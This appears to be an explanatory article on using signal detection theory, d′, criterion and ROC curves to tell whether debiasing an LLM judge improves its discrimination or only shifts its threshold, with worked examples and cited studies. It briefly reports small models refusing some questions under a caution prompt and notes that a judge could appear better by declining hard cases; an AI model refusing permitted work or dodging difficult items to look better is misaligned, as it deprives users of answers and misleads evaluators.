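# Does debiasing an AI judge at inference time improve its discrimination or only move its threshold?

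## What a judge's sensitivity and criterion are

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using a large language model (LLM) to evaluate what other models write. It spread because human raters are slow and expensive. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic setup, in which the model receives the material with a prompt that sets the task, and returns an evaluation. A judge can score an answer, say from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and accuracy. It can accept or reject, as when the prompt asks whether an article supports a given sentence. It can also pick the better of two answers to the same question, which is called a pairwise choice. Reward models, which grade answers while developers train other models, are judges too. They are typically LLMs that output a single number instead of text.

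Judges also respond to cues, which are features that carry no information about quality but still sway the verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced CALM, a benchmark of twelve such biases, and Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested nine of them on newer judges. A judge may favour the answer in a certain position, the longer answer, the one with an invented citation, or the one that 90% of people allegedly prefer. An angry or cheerful tone can also change the verdict. The effects of these cues differ between generations of models. For two judges from 2024, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same prompt did. For five LLM judges from 2026, it changed at most 6 more. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the 2026 judges penalize it, even when it is added to the better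 answer.

Retraining a judge to remove a bias takes data and computing power, and someone who reaches the judge through a company's interface may not be able to do it. Inference-time debiasing intervenes while the judge runs and leaves its weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. Prompting is the simplest method. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, but the 2026 judges still marked down padded answers. In activation steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to a verdict. The vector can, for instance, push the judge away from the pattern that appears when it reads a fake citation.

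If a judge catches more bad answers after one of these fixes, it may have become better at telling bad answers from good ones, or just more likely to call any answer bad. The number of caught errors rises in both cases. Psychologists met this problem decades ago in experiments on hearing and memory, and they use signal detection theory to deal with it.

### Two overlapping curves and a threshold

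*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account, which applies easily to a judge that flags bad answers. Each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is bad. Bad answers give more on average, but a good answer with clumsy phrasing can look suspicious, and a fluent mistake can look fine. On a graph with evidence along the bottom, the good answers form one bell curve and the bad answers form an overlapping curve further to the right. The judge flags every answer whose evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. If the judge gives scores from 1 to 10, the user sets the threshold, for example by rejecting everything below 6.

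Flagging a bad answer is a hit, and flagging a good one is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of the bad answers' curve to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the good answers' curve to the right of it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The judge can catch more bad answers while flagging fewer good ones only if the curves overlap less.

Stanislaw and Todorov collect cases from other fields where a moved threshold is easily mistaken for a change in ability. Hypnosis sometimes improves recall, but hypnotised people also report more things that never happened, so they may only be more willing to report memories they are unsure of. In 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This puzzled the profession until it emerged that they were partly applying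 different thresholds. The closest parallel to prompting a judge is instructing a jury. Instructions about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they can tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

### Calculating d′ and c

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the point where the curves cross to the threshold. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA:

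d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion p into the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 0.99, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −0.99.

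A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell the groups apart, and a c of 0 means that it favours neither verdict. When flagging is the positive verdict, a positive c means that the judge is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that it flags readily. If acceptance were the positive verdict, c would change sign and d′ would stay the same, so a value of c is hard to interpret without knowing which verdict counts as positive. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to LLMs that audit other models' recommendations, and also treats rejection as positive. It criticises ordinary accuracy scores because accuracy can rise either when the auditor discriminates better or when it becomes more inclined to reject, and the score does not show which has happened.

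For example, a judge might flag 50 of 100 bad answers and 16 of 100 good ones. Its d′ is 0 − (−0.99), or 0.99, and its c is about +0.5. It is right about 50 bad answers and 84 good ones, so its accuracy is 67%. The user then adds a warning to the prompt that some of the answers contain subtle errors, and the judge flags 84 of the bad answers and 50 of the good. Accuracy is still 67% and d′ is still 0.99, but c has fallen from about +0.5 to about −0.5. The judge has lowered its threshold by one standard deviation, which adds 34 hits and 34 false alarms. A test that used only bad answers would show the hit rate rising from 50% to 84% but would miss the added false alarms.

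If the judge had instead flagged 84 of the bad answers and still only 16 of the good ones, its discrimination would have improved, with d′ doubling to about 1.99, c at 0 and accuracy at 84%.

Accuracy stayed the same after the warning partly by chance, because the threshold ended up as far below the crossing point as it had been above it. If the warning had moved the threshold half as far, to c = 0, the judge would have flagged 69% of the bad answers and 31% of the good ones. Accuracy would have risen to 69% with no gain in discrimination.

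Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have to be adjusted because their z scores are infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of answers in each group. A judge that flags 100 of 100 bad answers then has a hit rate of 99.5%, and one that flags 20 of 20 has 97.6%. The z scores are 2.58 and 1.98, so when a judge's hit rate is near 100%, d′ depends noticeably on how many answers the researchers tested.

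### When most answers are good

In practice, the two groups are rarely the same size. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are good and the judge's rates are the same as on the balanced set. Before the warning, it judges 50 bad answers and 756 good ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 81%. After the warning, it judges 84 bad answers and only 450 good ones correctly, for an accuracy of 53%. Accuracy falls by 27 percentage points, even though d′ has not changed and the same shift left accuracy unchanged on the balanced set.

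| Judge | Bad flagged | Good flagged | d′ | c | Accuracy, 50% good | Accuracy, 90% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 50% | 16% | 0.99 | +0.5 | 67% | 81% |
| After the warning | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| Threshold at the crossing point | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| Improved judge | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

A judge that never flags anything would score 90% on the lopsided set and beat every judge in the table. Tuning the original judge for accuracy would make it flag almost nothing too, because with a d′ of 0.99, the most accurate threshold is so high that the judge flags about 4% of the bad answers.

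*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real choice of this kind at Meta, between two judges tested on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which violated a policy. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other responses. The second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge is more accurate, at 90% against 85%. But the first has a d′ of about 1.76 and a c of +0.18, while the second has a d′ of about 1.60 and a c of +0.64. So the first judge discriminates slightly better despite its lower accuracy, and the two differ mostly in their thresholds.

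Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations caught and the share of acceptable responses passed. It has the advantage of not depending on how common violations are, but it does depend on the threshold. In the example above, it is 67% at c = ±0.5 and 69% at c = 0, although the judge's d′ is the same.

The rate of agreement with human raters also doesn't show whether a judge is stricter or more lenient than they are. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared two judges with human labels and found that DeepSeek agreed with the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%. But DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected.

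### Choosing between two answers

A pairwise choice fits the same scheme as flagging if one of the two picks counts as the positive verdict, even though the judge always has to pick something. Take a judge that compares its own answers with another model's, and let "picks its own answer" be positive. A hit is then a pair where its own answer is better and it picks that answer. A false alarm is a pair where the other answer is better but it picks its own. The evidence is how much better its own answer seems to the judge, and c shows how large that difference must be before the judge picks it.

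Suppose, as before, that the judge's own answer is better in 100 pairs and worse in another 100, and that it picks its own answer in 84 of the first group and 50 of the second. Its d′ is 0.99 and its c is −0.5, a lean towards itself. After a fix, it picks its own answer in 50 of the first group and 16 of the second. Its d′ is unchanged and its c is now +0.5, so it leans against itself as much as it used to lean towards itself, which is an overcorrection. The fall in undeserved wins from 50 to 16 would look like success if reported alone, but at least 34 verdicts that were correct before the fix are now wrong. Such verdicts are called collateral errors.

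Stanislaw and Todorov note that the share of correct choices in such a task is a pure measure of sensitivity if the chooser favours neither option beforehand. A judge that prefers its own answers or the first position does not meet that condition. Collot and colleagues consider plain accuracy suitable for pairwise judging because the labels are balanced by design. That works if the positive verdict is "first answer" and the researchers shuffle the order. But if the positive verdict is "own answer", a strong model's answer may well deserve to win most of the time, in which case the base rate matters again.

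Values of d′ from single answers and from pairs are also not comparable, because a pair gives the judge two pieces of evidence. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.99 on single answers should pick correctly in about 76% of pairs, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.41 for that result.

### What a new threshold can repair

Whether a fix changed a judge's sensitivity or its threshold matters because a misplaced threshold is easy to correct by other means. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026), a medical image model at its default threshold labeled nearly everything abnormal. In one task, it caught 99.4% of the abnormal cases but also flagged 89.2% of the normal ones. Moving the threshold on its output probability from 0.5 to 0.899, without changing the model, lowered these rates to 74.0% and 18.1%.

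The same case shows that d′ can change when discrimination does not. The model's scores were identical at both thresholds, but the formula gives a d′ of about 1.3 at the default threshold and about 1.6 at the new one. The formula assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the equal-width assumption on three small models answering trivia questions, using the probability that a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. The assumption failed in all 42 conditions. A small change in d′ beside a large change in c is therefore weak evidence that discrimination has changed. Determining whether it has changed requires rates measured at many thresholds rather than a single pair, which is what ROC curves and the area under them (AUC) are based on.

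Ten labelled examples are sometimes enough to correct a threshold that is badly off, but an estimate from so few is too noisy to improve one that is nearly right. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports tests of Jev, a model that returns a probability for each allowed answer, as a detector of misbehaviour in AI systems. Its median F1, a score that combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are right, was 0.706 with the default threshold and 0.793 with one fitted on ten labelled examples. The gain came from benchmarks whose labels nobody had validated, mostly ones where Jev ranked the cases well but flagged too few. On the validated benchmarks the default was already about right, and refitting on ten labels lowered F1 by 0.025.

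No threshold can separate curves that overlap. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of adjusting judges' scores to match human ratings, using labelled examples from five datasets. Most of the methods brought the scores significantly closer to the human ones, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after the adjustment. Rank correlation is 1 when judge and humans put the answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Most of the methods cannot reorder the answers because they never map a higher score below a lower one. To change the order, a correction has to use something besides the score, such as the answer's length when the bias is tied to length.

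Low sensitivity and a misplaced threshold need different remedies, so mistaking one for the other wastes effort. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the usual cause is a drifting threshold, which has remedies that would not help with declining sensitivity. In Cacioli's view, an LLM that cannot tell good answers from bad needs better training or a better model, while one that can tell them apart but responds too readily needs only recalibration.

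Unlike instructions to jurors, which move only the threshold, a prompt written to change a model's caution can also damage its discrimination. When Cacioli used a prompt that asked for caution on the trivia questions, the criterion moved by only 0.01 to 0.11. Sensitivity, in a version that allows for curves of unequal width, fell by 0.11 to 0.25, and two of the models refused to answer 8% and 11% of the questions. These were small models answering questions rather than judging answers, so the result may not carry over to the large models that now serve as judges.

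## Measuring a judge with ROC curves

One hit rate and one false-alarm rate describe a judge at a single threshold. An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows both rates at every threshold that the judge's scores allow. Here the positive verdict is acceptance, so a hit is a good answer that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a bad answer that it accepts, and a positive c means that the judge is biased toward rejecting.

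### From scores to a curve

Suppose a judge scores 100 good and 100 bad answers from 1 to 5. Among the good answers, 40 get a 5, 30 get a 4, 15 get a 3, 10 get a 2 and 5 get a 1. Among the bad answers, 10 get a 5, 20 get a 4, 20 get a 3, 25 get a 2 and 25 get a 1. We build the curve by computing the true and false positive rates for the strictest rule, which accepts only answers with a 5, and then computing them again each time we lower the minimum score by one.

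| Accept if the score is | Good accepted | Bad accepted | d′ | c | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | +0.77 | 0.30 |
| 4 or more | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 or more | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 | 0.35 |
| 2 or more | 95% | 75% | 0.97 | −1.16 | 0.20 |

The false-alarm rate goes along the bottom of the graph and the hit rate up the side, so each rule gives one point. A rule that accepts nothing gives the bottom-left corner, and one that accepts everything gives the top-right. Straight lines between the points complete the curve. A judge that guesses at random accepts good and bad answers at the same rate, so its curve is the diagonal. A perfect judge's curve passes through the top-left corner.

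The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly drawn good answer scores higher than a randomly drawn bad one, counting a tie as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The example has 10,000 pairs of one good and one bad answer. The good answer scores higher in 6,700 of them, the two tie in 1,675, and the bad answer scores higher in 1,625. Adding half the ties to the 6,700 gives 7,537.5, so this judge's AUC is 0.754.

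Now suppose prompting the judge to be strict lowers every score above 1 by one point. A user who still accepts scores of 4 or more will accept 40% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, instead of 70% and 30%. The judge has moved to another point on the same curve. Its AUC falls slightly, to 0.748, but only because the answers that used to get a 2 are now tied with those that already had a 1.

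If the prompt had improved discrimination, the curve itself would have moved towards the top-left corner. The judge might then accept 85% of the good answers and still only 30% of the bad ones, a combination that no threshold on the old curve gives.

Making the judge's threshold stricter has the same effect on the ROC curve as making every answer look worse to the judge. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, point out that measures of response bias change in both cases. We therefore can't tell from a shift in c which change occurred, but this doesn't matter if we only want to know whether the judge ranks answers better.

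### Where graded scores come from

Plotting a detailed ROC curve requires finely graded scores, and a written verdict provides only a coarse one. The most direct source of finer scores is the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it writes the verdict. If the prompt asks for "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" can be the score. If it asks for a rating, the researcher can average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

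A judge may give one answer a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5, and another answer a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 3. The most probable rating is 4 both times, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves formally that single ratings can lose information in this way. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the average beat the most probable rating whether judges scored single answers, compared pairs or ranked lists. The most probable rating also produced more ties than any other method tested.

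Reasoning before the verdict can remove much of this graded information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also reports that judges often put nearly all the probability on one rating after step-by-step reasoning, so the average is close to the most probable rating. Dropping the reasoning often improved performance, in one case by 6.5 percentage points when the average was the score. A debiasing prompt that asks the judge to reason may therefore lower the AUC computed from token probabilities by making the scores coarser, even if the verdicts are as good as before.

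Many interfaces return only text. A researcher can then ask for a rating on a long scale, or run the judge ten times on each answer and use the share of acceptances, which gives 11 possible scores. The second method takes ten times as much compute and adds little when all ten runs agree.

Researchers can also ask the judge how confident it is. Stated confidence is often much too high, but an ROC curve uses only the order of the scores, so overconfidence doesn't affect the curve if the order is right. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked current models how sure they were of their own answers to exam questions. Most were overconfident, and on one test the gap between confidence and accuracy reached 59.6 percentage points. Still, models were generally correct more often on the answers they were surer of.

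If a judge gives only accept-or-reject verdicts, its ROC curve has a single point between the corners. The area under the curve is the average of the hit rate and the share of bad answers rejected. For the judge in the table, this area ranges from 0.60 to 0.70 depending on the rule, although its full curve has an AUC of 0.754. So it is misleading to compare an AUC computed from probabilities before a fix with one computed from verdicts after it.

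One point measured before a fix and one measured after are sometimes enough to show that discrimination improved. An ROC curve never falls from left to right, so if the fix raises the hit rate and lowers the false-alarm rate by more than chance would explain, the new point can't be on the old curve. The judge now discriminates better, at least around that threshold. When both rates rise or both fall, as they usually do after a warning or a call for caution, two points can't show whether discrimination changed without assumptions about the shape of the curve.

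d′ is also unstable when hit rates are near 100%. If a judge accepts all 100 good answers, the correction described earlier gives a z score of 2.58. Software that instead replaces 100% with 99.9% gives 3.09, so d′ differs by half a unit for the same verdicts. Even without a correction, small differences near 100% have large effects on d′. When Cacioli gave models four-option trivia questions, 94.5% correct corresponded to a d′ of 2.85 and 97.5% to 3.31. Judges in an experiment with reasoning traces, described later, have this problem.

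### When the two curves have different widths

A graph of z(H) against z(FA) shows whether the two evidence curves are equally wide, as the formula for d′ assumes. If both are bell curves, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the width of the bad answers' curve divided by the width of the good answers' curve, so a slope of 1 means the widths are equal.

In Cacioli's trivia study, where the two groups were a model's own correct and incorrect answers, the slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, so the evidence for correct answers was more spread out than the evidence for incorrect ones. Cacioli suggests this is because a model has learned some facts very well and others barely, while its wrong guesses have more uniform, middling probabilities. The slopes were lowest, at 0.52 to 0.63, in the two models trained to follow instructions. People in memory experiments typically have a slope of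 about 0.80. It isn't known whether large models have similar slopes when they judge other models' answers.

When the two curves have unequal widths, d′ changes with the threshold, as a comparison of two judges with an AUC of 0.76 shows. The first has curves of equal width and a d′ of 1 at every threshold. The second has a slope of 0.6. At a strict threshold, it accepts 5% of the bad answers and 44% of the good ones, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.48. At a lenient threshold, it accepts 50% of the bad answers and 80% of the good ones, and d′ is 0.82. A prompt that only moved this judge from the strict threshold to the lenient one would therefore appear to cut its sensitivity by almost half, and the opposite move would look like a large improvement.

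A measure called d_a allows for unequal widths. With s for the slope, it is

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

For the second judge it is 1.0 at both thresholds. But estimating s takes several points, so d_a can't be computed from a single pair of rates. d_a also depends on how the researcher groups the scores. In Cacioli's data, switching from score bands of equal width to bands with equal numbers of answers changed d_a for one model, Mistral, by 0.45 on average. The AUC was stable under both methods.

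The curves of these two judges cross. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the equal-width judge accepts 26% of the good answers and the other accepts 44%. At a rate of 50%, the equal-width judge accepts 84% and the other 80%. A developer who wants to lose as few good answers as possible should therefore prefer the equal-width judge, while one who wants a small, clean set of good answers should prefer the other. A fix could turn one curve into the other without changing the AUC, so the curve is worth plotting even when the AUC stays the same.

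Cacioli's main experiment tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, acts as a threshold. The three models answered the questions at seven temperatures, in 168,000 trials. If temperature only moved the threshold, c would have changed and the AUC would have stayed the same. But between the lowest and highest temperature, the AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, and c moved from about −2.9 towards −1.4, so the models became less ready to treat their answers as correct. Accuracy fell. For the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3, the AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857 while accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

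The high temperature changed the answers the model wrote and moved the probabilities of its right and wrong answers further apart, without adding to its knowledge. A judge that reads a finished answer and replies with one token should be less affected, because temperature does not change how answers rank by the probability of "yes" relative to "no". A judge that reasons first will write different reasoning at a different temperature, which can change its ranking. Researchers who test a fix should therefore keep the temperature the same before and after.

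Prompting may come closer to moving only the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested whether 13 models complied with requests, refused them or asked for clarification. With other factors set aside, system prompt type accounted for about 8% of the variance in d′ and 29% of the variance in c, while prompt clarity accounted for 1% and 19%. If the evidence curves had unequal widths here too, some of the small effect on d′ may have come from moving thresholds. However, the models were deciding how to respond to a user, and judging answers may be different.

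### Measures in current use

Most evaluations of judges report a simpler measure than a curve. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which can be calculated from Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The last column of the table above lists J, and on the graph it is the height of a point above the diagonal. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the two measures always rank judges in the same order.

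They argue for J because judges are often used to compare how often different models do something. If two models truly differ by 20 percentage points in how often they break a policy, a judge with a J of 0.61 will on average measure a difference of about 12 points, and a judge with a higher J will preserve more of the real difference. In 100,000 simulated comparisons with three judges each, choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the one that ranked the models best 75% of the time, against 68% for ordinary accuracy and 62% for F1. J can also be calculated from verdicts alone, and on the researchers' own datasets its correlation was 0.88 with AUC and 0.56 with F1.

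This makes J good for choosing between judges that will run at fixed thresholds. It's less suitable for finding out what a fix did, because J ranges from 0.20 to 0.40 along the single curve in the table.

Another of Collot and colleagues' cases shows how little a single ROC point can establish about a judge. Of 1,000 responses, 200 belonged to the class that the judges were looking for. One judge found 25% of them with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and the other found 20% with no false alarms. J is slightly higher for the first judge, at 0.225 against 0.20. With the usual correction, d′ is much higher for the second, at about 2.4 against 1.3, but much of that gap depends on how the correction treats the zero false-alarm rate. One ROC curve could pass through both points, in which case the judges differ only in their thresholds. Collot and colleagues advise users who have scores to pick the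 threshold with the highest J, using separate labelled data. Comparing each version of a judge at its own best threshold would also make a before-and-after test fairer.

Other researchers leave the judge as it is and correct the totals that it reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening:

true share of good answers = (share accepted − FA) / (H − FA)

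Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good. The judge in the table will pass 54% of all the model's answers if it accepts scores of 4 or more, and 71% if it accepts scores of 3 or more. A debiasing prompt that changes the threshold can therefore raise or lower a model's reported score by many points without any change in the model or in the judge's discrimination. The formula gives 60% from either figure if it uses the judge's rates at that threshold, so the rates must be measured again after every change to the prompt.

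The correction adjusts the total but doesn't change any individual verdict. It assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled examples as on the new answers. Lee and colleagues show that, unlike several other corrections, it stays accurate when the share of good answers differs between the two sets. It can still fail if the new answers are longer or contain more citations, and the judge is biased by length or citations. Lee and colleagues also discuss a version that takes such features into account.

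The formula divides by J, so a judge that barely separates good from bad answers needs many labels. Choi and colleagues had eight models check each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Estimating the checker's error rates would have taken fewer human labels than having people check a random sample of answers, but only in 6 of the 56 pairings. On a similar test with images, it would not have taken fewer labels in any pairing.

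Claude Sonnet 5's high accuracy as a checker was misleading. It judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but GPT-5.5 got about 81% of the questions right, so a checker that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. Using Claude Sonnet 5 would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. On the questions with images, GPT-5.5 as a checker accepted 84.4% of the correct answers and 40.2% of the incorrect ones. Its d′ was therefore about 1.26 and its c was −0.38, which means it clearly leaned towards accepting answers.

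Some measures of bias count only one kind of change in a judge's verdicts. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, covering twelve cues. For most cues, they added the cue to the worse answer, for instance by giving it a citation. Their Bias Sensitivity Rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong once the cue is present. It excludes verdicts that were already wrong, so a judge's ordinary mistakes don't count as bias.

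It also leaves out the verdicts that improve. The researchers report these separately, and they change the picture considerably:

| Judge | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Bias Sensitivity Rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,087 | 118 | 35.2% | 69.1% | 47.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 384 | 291 | 10.2% | 83.9% | 81.8% |

The cues clearly pulled GPT-3.5 Turbo towards worse answers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the net pull was real but much smaller than the 10.2% rate, because gains offset most of the lost verdicts. Some flips in both directions probably came from noise, or from other changes a model made when it rewrote the answers. For one reward model with a rate of 11.4%, the losses didn't outnumber the gains by a statistically significant margin.

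The rate doesn't reveal overcorrection either. A judge that marked down every answer with a citation would do very well on the citation test, because the citation is always in the worse answer. To catch this, a test also needs pairs where the cue is on the better answer.

### The dispute over fake-news games

Psychologists have had the same debate about people rather than AI judges. In the online game *Bad News*, players run a fake-news operation and learn its tricks, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* does the same for misinformation about COVID-19. In several studies, players rated true and fake headlines from 1 to 7 before and after playing. They trusted the fake ones less afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the games taught people to spot misinformation.

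Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five of these studies. They treated each of the seven ratings as a possible threshold for calling a headline true, built an ROC curve for each test and calculated each participant's AUC. They also calculated a bias index from −1 to 1, where a positive value means that someone is reluctant to call headlines true. In one experiment, the AUC was 0.88 both before and after *Bad News*, while the bias index went from −0.16 to 0.14. In the largest study, with 13,564 players, the AUC rose only from 0.88 to 0.91, and the standardized change in bias was more than twice as large.

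The fake-news games mostly made players more suspicious of all headlines, including true ones. Across the experiments, the AUC rose by 0.17 standard deviations after the games and by 0.09 in the control groups, most of which played Tetris, but this difference was not significant. Bias rose by 0.57 after the games and by 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference. In one study, both the game and control groups discriminated better a week later, apparently because the later headlines were easier.

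The original studies mostly compared average ratings. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke) warns that even the gap between average ratings for true and fake items depends on where people set their thresholds. The strict prompt described earlier had a similar effect on the judge's scores. Good answers averaged 3.90 and bad ones 2.65 before the prompt, a gap of 1.25, which fell to 1.05 afterward although the order of the answers hardly changed.

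*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and reached the opposite conclusion, that games and videos of this kind improved discrimination and did not make people more suspicious overall. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* finds the analysis strong but notes that all the data came from the research group that developed the approach. If the group's fake headlines shared obvious signs of being fake, people could learn those signs without getting better at judging real news. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that *Bad News* improved discrimination of Indian headlines.

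Signal detection theory doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of test items. For example, a debiasing prompt tested only on fake citations from one template could raise the AUC by helping the judge recognise that template.

### What a before-and-after test should report

A test of a debiasing method should use the same answers before and after, with the cue on both good and bad answers. One comparison run should repeat the original prompt to show how many verdicts change by chance. Another should add an irrelevant instruction of similar length as a control, as Tetris was for the games. All runs should use the same settings and obtain scores in the same way.

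Researchers should state which verdict counts as positive and give the numbers of hits and false alarms, not only percentages, so that readers can calculate d′ and c with whatever correction they prefer. If the judge provides graded scores, they should also report the AUC and plot both ROC curves. They should count the verdicts that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, because the total number correct can stay the same even when debiasing introduces many new errors. They should also count refusals and unreadable replies, since otherwise a judge could seem to improve by declining to answer the difficult cases.

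A small test can't reliably detect a small difference in AUC. With 100 good and 100 bad answers, an AUC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.07 in either direction. Judging the same answers with and without debiasing makes the comparison more precise, because an answer that is hard to judge is usually hard both times, but researchers still have to report the margin of error for the difference.

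A single AUC over all answers is also not enough when the bias depends on a cue such as length. Removing the bias can change how the judge ranks long answers against short ones without helping it rank answers of the same length.

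## Biases that depend on a feature of the answer

A judge that favours long answers may still tell good from bad perfectly well among answers of the same length, but it applies a more lenient criterion to long answers than to short ones. Debiasing can therefore bring these two criteria closer together, rather than change the judge's sensitivity or move its criterion for all answers. Acceptance is again the positive verdict here, so a positive c means that the judge is reluctant to accept.

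### The cue as a bonus

Suppose that the evidence in favour of an answer has three parts:

evidence = quality + b × cue + noise

Quality is 1.5 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The cue is 1 if the answer contains, say, a made-up citation, and 0 if it doesn't. The bonus b is 2. Half of the answers, chosen at random, have the citation, so it is unrelated to quality. The evidence averages 0 for bad answers and 1.5 for good ones when there is no citation, and 2 and 3.5 when there is one, so a bad answer with a citation tends to look better than a good answer without one.

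If the judge accepts everything above 1.75, the midpoint of these four averages, it gets the following results:

| Answers | Good accepted | Bad accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a citation | 40% | 4% | 1.5 | +1 |
| With a citation | 96% | 60% | 1.5 | −1 |
| All | 68% | 32% | 0.94 | 0 |

The judge discriminates equally well in both groups, but its criteria differ by 2, which is exactly the bonus. The last row is misleading because it suggests poor discrimination and no leaning, whereas the judge discriminates fairly well and leans strongly in opposite directions in the two groups.

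The bonus shifts the measured criterion, c, even though it changes how good the answer looks and not the threshold. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues warn psychologists about this ambiguity, which came up earlier with ROC curves.

The AUC also depends on which answers are compared. Within-cue AUC compares good and bad answers that either both have the citation or both lack it. In these pairs, the good answer scores 1.5 higher on average, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 because both scores are noisy. The good answer therefore scores higher in about 86% of pairs, which is an AUC of 0.86.

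Pooled AUC compares all good answers with all bad ones. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, show that it is a weighted average of the AUCs for each combination of groups. In half of the example's pairs, both answers have the citation or both lack it, and the AUC is 0.86. In a quarter, only the good answer has the citation, and the AUC is 0.99. In the remaining quarter, only the bad answer has it, and the AUC is 0.36. The bonus lowers the pooled AUC to 0.77 because an AUC of 0.86 has much less room to rise than to fall.

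### Removing too little or too much

A fix might subtract some amount from the evidence for every cited answer. The effect depends on the amount:

| Subtracted from cited answers | Within-cue AUC | AUC, only the bad answer cited | AUC, only the good answer cited | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 2 (the exact bonus) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
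| 3 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 4 (twice the bonus) | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

Removing exactly the bonus lifts the pooled AUC from 0.77 to 0.86, although the judge gets no better at ranking answers of the same kind. Removing twice the bonus overcorrects and brings the pooled AUC back to 0.77. The judge then ranks a good answer with a citation below a bad one without a citation 64% of the time. The original and overcorrected judges have the same pooled AUC, so you can't tell the direction of a bias from it.

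Subtracting 2 from every answer's score, with or without citations, makes the judge stricter but changes neither AUC. A rise in within-cue AUC therefore indicates better discrimination, while a rise in pooled AUC alone means the fix has aligned the judge's criteria for cited and uncited answers.

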